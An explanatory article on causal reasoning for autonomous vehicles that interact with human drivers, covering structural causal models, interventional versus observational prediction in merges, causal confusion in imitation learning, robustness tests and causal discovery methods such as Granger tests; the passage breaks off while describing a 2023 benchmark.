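# Causal reasoning for autonomous vehicles that interact with human drivers: modelling and reducing risks to physical and mental well-being

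## What is causal reasoning about other drivers?

Causal reasoning about other drivers means working out how a vehicle's behaviour changes what nearby drivers do, and what they would have done had it behaved differently. In research on autonomous vehicles, the ego vehicle is the autonomous car whose decisions are under study, and an "other driver" is a human driving a nearby vehicle. When an ego vehicle brakes hard on a motorway, the driver behind may brake, swerve or run into it. Engineers want to know which of these responses the ego vehicle caused, because a different decision could have prevented them.

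The mathematics of causal reasoning comes largely from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) recalls that only a few decades ago scientists had no way to write an equation for the obvious fact that mud does not cause rain. Epidemiologists and social scientists adopted the new notation early. Researchers began applying it to interactions between vehicles much more recently, and much of that work comes from one group at Oxford.

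### The parts of a driving system

Engineers have traditionally split an autonomous vehicle's software into four subsystems: perception, prediction, planning and control (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the surrounding lanes, signals, cars and pedestrians. Prediction estimates where other road users will go over the next few seconds. Planning selects a path and speed for the autonomous vehicle, and control converts that plan into commands for the steering, motor and brakes.

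Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a system now in commercial service that uses cameras to read signs and traffic lights, lidar to measure three-dimensional shape with laser pulses, and radar to track speed through rain and fog. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component then predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car, and a separate layer checks each path. Across the industry, the four parts have become less separate in this way. Guan and colleagues describe newer end-to-end systems in which developers train perception, prediction and planning together to improve the final plan. However, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that engineers can trace a failure to a particular part far more easily when the parts are separate.

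At the prediction stage, an autonomous car's software estimates how human drivers will move. It has no direct access to their intentions, goals or planned manoeuvres, as Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, so it must infer these from motion, context and traffic rules. Once the car carries out its plan, human drivers react to what it does. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites an analysis of two traffic datasets in which people kept shorter and steadier time gaps behind autonomous cars than behind human-driven ones. Other work it cites found that drivers responded differently to autonomous cars only when they could recognise them as autonomous. People might keep a shorter gap because they trust the machine or because it drives more smoothly, and comparing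 gaps cannot show which.

### Cause and effect as a set of equations

*Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions* (Howard, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, develops its methods on a small scene with three cars. Two drive close together in one lane, with clear road ahead of them and behind, which Howard calls a two-vehicle convoy. The third travels in another lane. If the lead car slows, the follower has to respond or risk a collision. If the lead car speeds up, the follower has room to do the same but doesn't have to. The follower can also influence the lead driver, who may speed up if the follower closes in quickly. The third car affects neither of them.

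A structural causal model, or SCM, puts such a scene into equations. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a tuple of four items, (U, V, F, P(U)):

- V is the set of endogenous variables, the quantities that the model explains. For the convoy these could be the rainfall, the speeds of all three cars and the follower's acceleration.
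- U is the set of exogenous variables, outside factors that the modeller leaves unexplained, such as how much of a hurry the follower is in.
- F is the set of structural equations. Each endogenous variable has one, which computes its value from its direct causes and from outside factors.
- P(U) is a probability distribution over the outside factors. All the randomness in the model sits here: fix the values of U, and the equations determine everything else.

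The same model has a graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In a simple version of the convoy, arrows run from rainfall to the lead car's speed and to the third car's speed. Two more run to the follower's acceleration, one from the lead car's speed and one from the follower's own. No arrow joins the third car to the follower, and that absence is a substantive assumption. The graph may not contain loops, which looks awkward for two drivers who react to each other. Modellers get round this by giving every variable a separate copy for each moment, so that the lead car's speed now affects the follower a moment later, and the reverse. (Long recordings then need a great many copies, one of the problems behind the extended SCMs that Howard and the roboticist Lars Kunze designed for vehicles.)

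Rainfall is a confounder here, a common cause of two things that do not affect each other. In a downpour, the third car and the lead car both slow, and the follower brakes because the lead car slowed. An observer who ignored the weather would find that the third car's speed and the follower's braking are correlated, and might conclude that one driver was watching the other. Howard's textbook illustration is the correlation between ice-cream sales and murders, which both depend on the climate. Weather can disturb both a vehicle's sensor readings and its measurement of its own movement, so a system trained on mixed weather may learn a false link between the two.

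Howard regards confounding as a lesser worry in this field, since causes come before effects and often only a few of the cars in a scene influence one another. This may well be right, but it is difficult to check because most of the datasets in the thesis contain too little information about possible confounders to measure how much error they cause. Howard values causal models mainly for the explanations they support.

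### Three kinds of question

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels, which the table applies to the convoy. The table's last column follows *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023).

| Kind of question | Notation | Example | What the model must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y ∣ x) | The lead car is slowing. How likely is the follower to brake? | Joint probabilities, which recordings can supply |
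| Intervention | P(y ∣ do(x)) | If someone makes the lead car slow to 20 m/s, how likely is the follower to brake? | Probabilities, plus a graph whose arrows stand for causes |
| Counterfactual | P(y<sub>x</sub> ∣ x′, y′) | The lead car slowed and the follower braked. Would the follower have braked had the lead car kept its speed? | The structural equations themselves |

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. This removes every arrow that points into X. If an observer sees the third car slow to 20 m/s, that observation makes both rain and braking by the follower more likely. If a remote operator instead forces the third car down to 20 m/s, its speed gives no evidence about the weather, and the probability that the follower brakes does not change.

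Seeing and doing can lead to opposite conclusions. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an imaginary population in which a quarter of the people have natural resistance to a disease. Doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with hypertension, and in this population only resistant people have hypertension. Among those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet if a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, and if nobody received it, 40% would. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else, and the doctors have mostly given it to the people it helps. The same model can be used to calculate that, of the patients who went untreated and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken the drug. No trial could produce this counterfactual figure, because nobody can observe what would have happened to those same patients with treatment.

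Causal relevance can also change from one moment to the next. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions for driving models, describes an ego vehicle approaching a junction with a green light, a pedestrian beside the crossing and a parked car on the shoulder. The light is "active" because it causes the ego vehicle to proceed. The pedestrian is "dormant" because the ego vehicle would respond if they stepped into the road, but they have not done so. The parked car is a "distractor" because it is visible but has no plausible influence. The test for "dormant" considers only the next half second. By this standard, the third car beside the convoy is a distractor while it cannot enter the convoy's lane. If it were alongside the gap and starting to drift across, it would be dormant, and a model with no arrow from it to the follower would soon be wrong.

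### A counterfactual worked by hand

To answer a counterfactual question, one needs an equation for the follower. Take this one, with invented numbers:

follower's acceleration = 0.5 × (lead speed − own speed) + u

Speeds are in metres per second and acceleration is in metres per second squared. The term u stands for everything else that acts on the follower at that moment. The lead car has slowed to 20 m/s. The follower is travelling at 25 m/s and brakes at 2.3 m/s², an acceleration of −2.3. Would the follower have braked if the lead car had stayed at 25 m/s? *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) sets out the standard three-step method for answering this question.

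1. **Abduction.** Use what happened to recover the outside factor. Since −2.3 = 0.5 × (20 − 25) + u, u must be 0.2.
2. **Action.** Set the lead car's speed to 25 m/s, whatever had made it slow down. The follower's own speed and u stay as they were.
3. **Prediction.** Run the equation again: 0.5 × (25 − 25) + 0.2 = 0.2.

The follower would have accelerated gently, at 0.2 m/s². The lead car's slowing therefore changed the follower's acceleration by 2.5 m/s². Changing the third car's speed has no effect on the result, because the equation doesn't include that speed.

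Abduction makes the answer specific to this driver on this occasion. Without it, the calculation answers an interventional question about followers in general. If u averages zero across drivers, a typical follower behind a lead car at 25 m/s would hold a steady speed. The extra 0.2 reflects the circumstances of the driver in the example, who may have been late for work or on a slight downhill slope. Here the evidence determines a single value for u, but in most real cases it only narrows the possibilities, and abduction gives a probability distribution over them.

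This result depends on the equation, however. If 0.5 is replaced with 0.4, the first step gives u = −0.3, and the follower would have braked slightly even if the lead car had never slowed. Both versions reproduce the observed braking exactly. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that data from one level almost always leaves questions at a higher level open. Even perfect recordings of traffic therefore cannot establish what an intervention would do without further assumptions.

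Howard and Kunze (2025), in *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction*, propose writing a causal model's equations from established knowledge of vehicle motion, control systems and planning rather than inferring them from recordings. This seems sound for the car itself, since the physics is well understood, but a driver is harder to model. Kacianka, Ibrahim and colleagues (2019), in *Extending Causal Models from Machines into Humans*, joined a model of a car's technical faults to a model of the person driving it onto a motorway, with separate steps for watching the mirror, the windscreen and the blind-spot warning. They note that engineers can monitor a machine as closely as they like, while observations of people stay incomplete and fuzzy. They were considering the driver inside the car, and an ego vehicle has even less information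 about other drivers, whom it observes only through its sensors.

### Physical and mental risk

Howard and Kunze observe that autonomous vehicles may endanger "the physical or mental well-being" of the human drivers they meet. Physical risk covers collisions and injuries to a driver who swerves off the road to avoid one. Mental risk covers undue stress, fear and loss of trust, and freedom from these is called psychological safety. A car that cuts in a few metres ahead of someone can frighten them badly without touching them, and such an incident will not appear in crash reports.

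Their own methods deal with physical interaction. In their model, each vehicle has a planner that sets goals, a controller that turns goals into steering and power, and a body that moves. Vehicles interact through links between their bodies. None of these components represents how a driver feels. Likewise, the convoy calculation gives the same result whether a follower who brakes at 2.3 m/s² is calm or terrified. To treat fear in the same way as physical interaction, a modeller would need a variable for it, an equation that connects it to the ego vehicle's behaviour, and a way to measure it so that the equation can be estimated.

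### Explaining, choosing and testing

Researchers put causal models of traffic to three uses, and a model that is good enough for one may fail at another.

Howard and Kunze mainly want to explain an event after it has happened, to establish who was accountable and to improve the next design. In their example, a red car pulls out to overtake while an oncoming green car accelerates, and the two crash. If either action had not happened, the cars would not have collided, so both actions pass the legal "but-for" test. The investigator has a complete record for answering this counterfactual question and can take as long as the calculation needs.

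Choosing an action is an interventional problem. Before an ego vehicle changes lanes, it has to compare what the driver behind would do if it moved now with what that driver would do if it waited. It must make this comparison before the gap closes, using only the last few seconds of that driver's behaviour, because there is no outcome yet to reason back from. Howard describes an early demonstration by Ricardo Cannizzaro and Kunze, in which a simulated robot crosses a grid where magnetic interference disturbs both its sensing and its movement. With a causal model of the interference, the robot can judge when a detour is worth the extra distance. The example includes no other drivers, so it leaves out most of what makes traffic difficult.

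Engineers test the vehicle's software by running it through many scenes, in which the simulated drivers must react to the vehicle being tested. Waymo considers replayed recordings insufficient because the surrounding traffic does not respond to what the car does, so it relies on closed-loop simulation, in which the other vehicles respond. Howard counts rerunning a recorded scene with one thing changed as a counterfactual because the starting conditions come from a real event, unlike those of a scene invented from scratch.

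In both cases, the result depends on how the simulated people behave. Rahmani and colleagues find that popular simulators still mostly use simple rules or replayed paths for the other vehicles. Suppose the simulated follower brakes according to the equation above, with a coefficient of 0.5, but the coefficient for real drivers is 0.3. An autonomous car that cuts in sharply could then pass every simulated test and still be hit from behind on the road.

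## Why can accurate prediction still mislead a vehicle about safety?

Engineers usually score a prediction model by comparing its forecasts with what drivers did in recorded traffic. A model can score well and still mislead an ego vehicle for three reasons. It may treat the ego vehicle's own plan as evidence of what other drivers intend. If it also controls the vehicle, it may have learned to rely on something that accompanies a human driver's decisions without causing them. Its output may also change when someone removes an irrelevant vehicle from the scene.

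### A merge that looks safer than it is

Suppose an ego vehicle is planning to merge into a gap in front of another driver. The numbers here are invented. Half of drivers are willing to yield. In the recordings, human drivers merge 90% of the time when the other driver is willing and 10% of the time when the other driver is unwilling, because they can usually tell which it is from a wave or a slight easing off. After a merge, willing drivers always slow down, and unwilling ones slow down 20% of the time. The table shows 1,000 such encounters.

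| | Willing drivers | Unwilling drivers | Drivers who slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers merge when they choose to | 450 merges, 450 slow | 50 merges, 10 slow | 460 of 500 (92%) |
| The ego vehicle merges every time | 500 merges, 500 slow | 500 merges, 100 slow | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

A model trained on recordings of people merging predicts an 8% chance that the other driver will fail to slow. That figure is correct for the recorded merges, because the people merging had chosen a good moment. The chance is 40% for an ego vehicle that merges because its route requires it, without choosing such a moment.

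In the notation for interventions, the two calculations differ only in their weights:

P(slow | merge) = P(willing | merge) × 1 + P(unwilling | merge) × 0.2 = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

P(slow | do(merge)) = P(willing) × 1 + P(unwilling) × 0.2 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60

Willingness is a confounder because it affects both whether a human merges and whether the other driver slows. More data of the same kind would not correct for this, since a million recorded merges would still give 92%, with a smaller margin of error.

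### Giving a predictor the ego vehicle's plan

*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) points out that a prediction model without the ego vehicle's plan must either allow for everything the vehicle might do or ignore interaction. The paper therefore supplies one road user's future path as an extra input when predicting another's. During training, however, that path is the one a real vehicle took, and parts of it were a response to the driver whose behaviour the model has to predict.

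Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, simulated two cars heading for the same point, each 15 metres away. The human's car was travelling at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s, so the human would normally go first. The robot car's plan was to accelerate hard, at 5 m/s², until it reached 10 m/s. In runs where both cars reacted to each other and the robot car happened to follow this path, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When the researchers forced the robot car to follow the plan whatever the human did, the human sometimes failed to yield. Even when the human did yield, they began braking much later.

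The error in this simulation has a different source from the one in the merge example, because no driver here has a hidden temperament. When both cars react, the robot car tends to speed up after the human has slowed for some other reason. Its complete path therefore contains information about what the human did earlier, unlike a path that a planner has just proposed. Tang and colleagues compare the mistake to assuming that the other driver knew the plan in advance.

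They then looked for the same leak in Trajectron++, an existing prediction model, using nuScenes, a collection of recorded urban driving. They split the ego vehicle's six-second future path into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast for the first two seconds. The ego vehicle's later actions cannot affect those two seconds, so the second and third parts should contribute nothing. Measured by the error in final position, each of them improved the forecast about a third as much as the first part did, although the amounts varied widely between scenes. The researchers traced the leak to one input channel, and when they blocked it, the later parts' contributions fell to zero on average.

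Blocking the leak lowered the model's score on one accuracy measure, the likelihood of the true path. The leaking version had improved that likelihood by 13.4% over a model without access to the plan, while the repaired version improved it by only 4.8%. Errors in distance hardly changed. An engineer choosing by likelihood would have picked the faulty version. Tang and colleagues argue that offline testing has this bias built in because nobody intervened on the vehicles in the recordings, so the recorded outcomes follow the conditional distribution.

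Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern at Waymo with *MotionLM*, a model that predicts traffic in half-second steps, with each vehicle's next step depending only on earlier ones. When they fixed one vehicle's path and let the model respond step by step, its main accuracy score was 3.7% higher than with no plan. When they showed it the whole path from the start, the score was 8.2% higher. They attribute the better score largely to forecasts that would make no sense as reactions to that vehicle. In their example, an autonomous car is stopped behind another car and is evaluating a plan to drive forward into the space that car occupies. In recordings, a car in this position moves off when the one in front does, so a model that sees the whole plan can predict that the lead car will move too, which makes the plan look safe.

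Respecting the order of events removes this leak but not the one in the merge example. When the ego vehicle starts to move across, a step-by-step model's forecast for the next step would still be close to 92%, because in its training data that move mostly happened in front of willing drivers. Seff and colleagues acknowledge that their method approximates an intervention only when there are no confounders.

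Some planners now use this step-by-step approach. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) overwrites the ego vehicle's predicted move with the planned one after every step, so that other drivers respond only to what it has done so far. This is closer to an intervention than to the "exact conditioning" described in the paper, because the software discards the model's estimate of how likely the ego vehicle was to make each move. With conditioning, the model would use that estimate to update its predictions of the other drivers. The planner set new records on two closed-loop benchmarks and improved most in interactive scenes. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) also reports safer and more efficient driving in closed-loop simulation than with a planner that predicts first and plans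 afterwards.

Distelzweig and colleagues also point out that a planner that ignores its own influence on other drivers assumes nobody will make room, so it waits too long and, in the extreme case, never moves. Better forecasts do not fix this. A vehicle can therefore be too cautious because it leaves its plan out of the forecast, or not cautious enough because it treats the plan as evidence of what other drivers will do. Most prediction benchmarks test for neither fault because they typically score forecasts made without the vehicle's own plan, according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025).

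### Actions that nobody took

Researchers can estimate the effect of an intervention from recordings if two conditions hold. First, no unobserved variable influences both the choice of action and what follows. Second, in every situation the data cover, someone has sometimes taken each of the available actions. *Space as an Interventional Invariant* (2026), a theoretical paper on spatial intelligence, sets out these conditions formally. The merge example violates the first condition. Dangerous driving usually violates the second, because few drivers let a conflict continue until they crash. As Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, recordings contain outcomes only for the actions that someone carried out.

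World models generate a possible future, often as video, for each path the ego vehicle might take. *ReSim* (2025) found that models trained only on safe, expert driving produce futures that are "consistently safe yet inaccurate" when the ego vehicle does something an expert would not. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measured the effect on 100 dashcam scenes that all ended in a collision. The researchers gave two existing models, Vista and GEM, the view half a second before impact and the path the car then followed. Vista generated a collision in 9 scenes and GEM in 12.

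These models most often avoided the crash by moving the ego vehicle off the path that the researchers had specified, for instance by stopping it early. The resulting videos therefore showed the outcome of a different action from the one specified. In other videos, the gap between the vehicles never closed, or the other vehicle faded from view.

The researchers' own model, which also learned from about 6,000 clips of real crashes, generated the collision in 86 of the 100 scenes. It also produced more false alarms, generating collisions in 8% of 50 uneventful clips from the same dashcam collection, compared with 2% for the other two models. The crash scenes in the test also came from that collection, which probably helped the researchers' model, but its low false-alarm rate suggests that it was not simply treating dashcam footage as a sign of a crash.

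This changed which action a planner chose. The researchers towed a pedestrian dummy across the path of a van, and the planner used each model to choose between driving on and braking. Once the dummy had started to cross, the planner chose to brake at 30% of decision points with Vista and at all of them with the new model. Before the crossing, it chose to brake unnecessarily at 3 of 30 points with the new model and at none with Vista. There were only six trials. Because a dummy on a cart does not react to a van, the experiment tested whether a model can predict a crash, but not whether it can predict another driver's response.

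Planning makes errors of this kind worse. A planner searches for the action with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to choose actions that the model wrongly predicts are safe. *SAFER* (2026) notes that searching beyond the training data can find better ways to drive, but that the model's errors bias the choice there, and that the experience needed to correct those errors consists of failures. Tang and colleagues recommend a separate detector for plans unlike any in the training data, so that the planner does not rely on forecasts for those plans.

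### Copying the wrong cue

Developers train many driving models to imitate what human drivers did in each recorded situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the danger with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings almost perfectly. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model has no cue to start braking. An identical model trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on other cues, such as a pedestrian in the road, and drives well.

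De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the inputs of models learning simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the model with this extra input matched the expert's moves more closely in recordings it had not seen, but scored lower when it played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A model that received the car's past positions matched held-out driving better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although collision counts varied widely for both models.

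The model easily learns to rely on the past because a driver who is braking now was probably braking a moment ago. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the result the copycat problem, in which the model repeats its last action. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) attributes the brake light example to confounding, because the hazard on the road is the hidden cause of both the light and the braking that follows.

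These errors also affect other drivers. In a variant called the inertia problem, a model that receives its own speed as an input learns that a stopped car stays stopped. The car may then fail to pull away at a green light and hold up everyone behind it. A car that starts braking late has to brake harder, which leaves the driver behind less time to respond.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a causal problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some earlier work attributed the problem to covariate shift instead, meaning that a model's own actions take it into situations that the recordings do not cover. The two explanations are compatible, since De Haan and colleagues argue that a wrong cue does no harm until covariate shift makes the test data differ from the training data.

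Their remedy was to train one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset works by asking an expert about situations where different subsets lead to different actions, or by letting the network act and scoring the result. An older method called DAgger asks an expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. Both methods use information beyond the original recordings. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes DAgger as general but resource-intensive, and finds that each of the less demanding fixes was designed for one form of the problem and that nobody has shown any of them to work on another.

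*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) reviews the fixes used in driving. PLUTO and PlanTF sometimes hide the vehicle ahead or the ego vehicle's own state during training, so that the planner cannot rely on them. CausalVAD adjusts statistically for typical contexts and achieved leading results on recorded driving. However, de Haan and colleagues found that causally confused models scored better on recordings than sound ones, so recorded driving is a weak test of such fixes. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) cites studies in which models achieved competitive results without seeing the road, using only the car's own motion and its navigation instructions.

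### Deleting vehicles that should not matter

Deleting an irrelevant vehicle from a scene should not change a forecast that rests on the right causes. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested this on Waymo's public dataset in *Causal Agents*. Five people watched each 20-second scene and marked every road user who might have influenced the autonomous vehicle that recorded it. The researchers counted a road user as relevant if even one person had marked them, yet only 13% qualified. They then deleted all the others and had several leading models predict the recording vehicle's path again.

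The result is usually summarised as a 25–38% change in the models' error, which is easy to misread because it counts both increases and decreases. For a model called MultiPath++, the average error was 0.376 metres, measured from the closest of its six predicted paths. Deleting the irrelevant road users changed the error by an average of 0.141 metres in either direction, which gives the 38% figure. But the average error rose only to 0.395 metres, because the forecast improved in 43% of scenes. These improvements are not reassuring, since nothing relevant had changed. In most scenes the error changed by no more than 0.1 metres, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and sometimes by as much as eight.

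The models distinguished to some extent between relevant and irrelevant road users. Deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 metres on average across the models, while deleting an equal number of irrelevant ones changed it by 0.051 metres. Much of the instability therefore came from emptying the scene. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that nearly empty scenes were rare in training, and that some models were inferring the road's position from parked cars. Both problems look fixable, since larger training sets made the models steadier, and randomly deleting stationary road users during training cut the change for one model from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. The fault in the merge example, by contrast, would remain even with more recordings.

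The labels are also only opinions about causes. Annotators were not expected to follow chains of influence, so in a queue of five cars only the nearest one counts. Deleting a car from the scene to test whether it matters can give the wrong answer even without human judgement. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, describe an ego vehicle waiting to turn left while two cars approach. If either car vanished, the other would still block the turn, so deleting them one at a time suggests that neither matters. Their method instead adds each car to an empty scene and measures how far the planned path moves, which correctly identifies both as relevant.

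Their method, which adds vehicles one at a time, has the opposite weakness. Suppose a slow lorry is ahead of the ego vehicle and a car is alongside. The car prevents the ego vehicle from overtaking, but it would not affect the plan on an otherwise empty road, so the method would mark it as irrelevant.

More recent models can fail removal tests outright. Oh and Lee took video from just before real accidents and masked either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a patch of background. People mostly changed their decision only when the cause was masked. Most of the vision-language models (which process both images and text) changed theirs about equally often in all three cases. One model's rates were 45.7%, 45.7% and 45.8%. These were fairly small open models, with up to seven billion parameters, so larger commercial systems may do better.

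A planner can also respond too little to a vehicle that matters. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes experiments that altered three planners' internal predictions of another vehicle, either to put that vehicle in the ego vehicle's way or to correct a mistaken forecast. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for one planner, 37 of 58 for the second and 40 of 64 for the third. The predictions clearly influence the plans, but in roughly two cases out of five, altering the prediction did not change the plan. Some of those cases may be harmless, because a plan can be sound even when a forecast is slightly off.

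### The case for predictive models

An ordinary predictive model can handle the merge example without a causal graph if its inputs include whether the other driver is willing to yield. All willing drivers slow after a merge, whether a human chose the moment or the ego vehicle forced it. Among unwilling drivers, 20% slow in both cases. Willingness is the confounder, so once the model includes it as an input, conditioning and intervening give the same result.

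Real cues are less complete than this. Suppose the ego vehicle can see whether the other driver eases off beforehand, which 80% of willing drivers and 20% of unwilling drivers do. Suppose also that human drivers still merge at the same rates of 90% and 10%, because they notice other signs as well. Of the drivers who ease off, 16% would fail to slow if the ego vehicle merged, but a model trained on the recordings predicts 2%. The cue improves the model's predictions and narrows the gap between predicted and actual risk from 32 percentage points to 14, but the model now understates the risk by a factor of about seven, up from five.

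Data from autonomous vehicles' own driving are better in this respect. When software decides to merge, developers can record every input to the decision. If the prediction model receives all of these inputs, no hidden sign of willingness can have influenced the choice. Waymo, for example, has a great deal of such data because its cars have driven more than 200 million miles by themselves. But a cautious fleet rarely tries a risky merge, so its data contain little evidence of how drivers would respond to one.

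Closed-loop training addresses that difficulty by letting a model act and exposing it to the results. If the ego vehicle decided whether to merge by tossing a coin, half of the drivers it merged in front of would be willing, and the records would show the correct 60%. Nobody would allow this on a public road, so developers do it in simulation, where a model can learn only how simulated drivers respond. *SAFER* let half-trained driving models and scripted disturbances run until they failed, and had an expert label every situation along the way. The resulting system completed more of its routes in the driving simulator CARLA than the alternatives tested.

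The same objection applies to causal models. If an engineer draws a single arrow from merging to slowing and leaves out drivers' willingness, they will calculate that P(slow | do(merge)) is 92%, which is as wrong as before despite the correct notation. If they include willingness but assume that 80% of drivers are willing, the result is 84%, which still leaves out most of the risk. Ma and colleagues note that calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies, cannot make up for a missing variable or a wrong structure.

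Despite these replies, high accuracy on recorded human driving does not by itself establish how another driver would respond if the ego vehicle chose its actions on a different basis from the recorded drivers. This does not mean that predictive models are unsafe or that a causal graph makes a vehicle safe. To get from 92% to 60% in the merge example, developers would need to observe drivers' willingness directly, collect merges whose timing did not depend on it, or know from another source how many drivers are willing and how each kind responds. More recordings of people merging when they chose to would not provide this information.

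## Can causal links between drivers be learned from recorded traffic?

Causal discovery means inferring from data which variables or actions affect which others. For the convoy, a perfect method would take the recorded speeds of the three cars and return a single causal link, from the lead car to the follower. Some existing methods come close to this in simulated traffic, but on short recordings of real traffic they miss real links or report many false ones.

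The surest way to find a causal link is an experiment, such as making an ego vehicle brake at random moments and recording whether the driver behind slows. Howard rules this out for driving because it would put lives at risk, and adds that investigators often want to understand a past event. The safety objection is weaker for harmless choices, such as indicating a second earlier, but testing those reveals little about how people respond to hard braking. Researchers have therefore mostly looked for causal links in recorded traffic.

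### Granger's test

The best-known method comes from the economist Clive Granger, who proposed in 1969 that a cause should contain information that helps to forecast its effect and that nothing else provides. To test whether the lead car affects the follower, an analyst fits two regressions to the follower's speed. The first uses only the follower's own past, and the second adds the lead car's past:

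f<sub>t</sub> = a<sub>1</sub>f<sub>t−1</sub> + … + a<sub>25</sub>f<sub>t−25</sub> + e<sub>t</sub>

f<sub>t</sub> = a<sub>1</sub>f<sub>t−1</sub> + … + a<sub>25</sub>f<sub>t−25</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>g<sub>t−1</sub> + … + b<sub>25</sub>g<sub>t−25</sub> + e<sub>t</sub>

Here f is the follower's speed, g is the lead car's speed, t counts tenths of a second and e is the remaining error. The analyst estimates the coefficients separately for each regression. With 25 past readings, both regressions cover the previous 2.5 seconds, which allows time for a driver to react and for the car to respond.

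The second regression always fits the recording at least as well, simply because it has more coefficients. An F-test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce:

F = [(S<sub>1</sub> − S<sub>2</sub>) / 25] / [S<sub>2</sub> / (n − 50)]

S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub> are the two sums of squared errors, and n is the number of readings that the regressions forecast. For example, a 30-second scene has 300 readings, of which 275 have a full 2.5 seconds of history, so n = 275. If including the lead car's past cuts the sum of squared errors from 10 to 8 (invented values), then F = (2/25) / (8/225) = 2.25. By chance alone, F would exceed about 1.56 only 5% of the time, so the method reports a link.

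In a 10-second scene, the same 20% improvement gives F = (2/25) / (8/25) = 0.25, so the method detects no link. Only 75 readings remain, and with so few, adding 25 coefficients would typically halve the error even if the lead car were irrelevant.

The test can also go wrong when a third car is present. In the downpour from the first section, the third car's past helps to forecast the follower's speed because both reflect the rain. The multivariate version of the test includes every other car's past in both regressions and adds the suspected cause's past only to the second. Once both regressions include the lead car's past, the third car's past should not improve the forecast. This works only for measured common causes.

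Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, caution that one time series can improve the forecast of another without causing it. If a lorry driver following a car sits high enough to see a queue ahead of it and brakes first, the lorry's past motion helps to forecast the car's braking. The test may then report a causal link from the lorry to the car.

### Other families of methods

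Constraint-based methods start with every possible link and delete those that the data do not support. For example, they delete the link between two cars' speeds if the correlation between those speeds disappears after accounting for a third variable. PCMCI, a version for time series, also accounts for each car's own past, because a car's speed changes little from one moment to the next, and two such smooth series can look related by chance.

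Noise-based methods try to infer the direction of a link from the part of each series that the other cannot explain. If the follower's speed depends on the lead car's speed plus random variation of its own, it contains traces of the lead car's random variation, but not the reverse. The classic version, LiNGAM, assumes straight-line relationships and needs random variation that does not follow a bell curve, since otherwise both directions fit equally well. TiMINo is more flexible and can return "do not know" when no model fits.

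Score-based methods rate each candidate graph by how well it fits the data, with a penalty for extra links, and search for the graph with the best score. Checking every graph would take too long, so DYNOTEARS fits a weight for every possible link at every delay, pushes small weights towards zero and keeps the links whose weights exceed a threshold.

Most of these methods assume that the data include every common cause. They also assume causal stationarity, which means that the same causal relations hold throughout the recording.

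### The 2023 benchmark

Howard and Kunze (2023), in *Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour*, tested ten methods on the convoy, using three sets of scenes:

- **Lyft.** Twenty autonomous vehicles recorded more than a thousand hours of driving in Palo Alto, California. The researchers inspected the scenes by hand and picked 50 in which one car noticeably responded to another. One of the two convoy cars was the recording vehicle itself, so where it was the follower, the response probably came from software.
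- **highD.** A drone filmed motorways at six places in Germany, with position errors typically under 10 cm. A program searched these recordings for convoys with a large enough change of speed and found 3,395 scenes.
- **Synthetic.** Simulated scenes lasted 50–70 seconds and contained 12 interactions each. The simulated follower adjusted its distance from the lead car after a fixed delay of 0.5 seconds.

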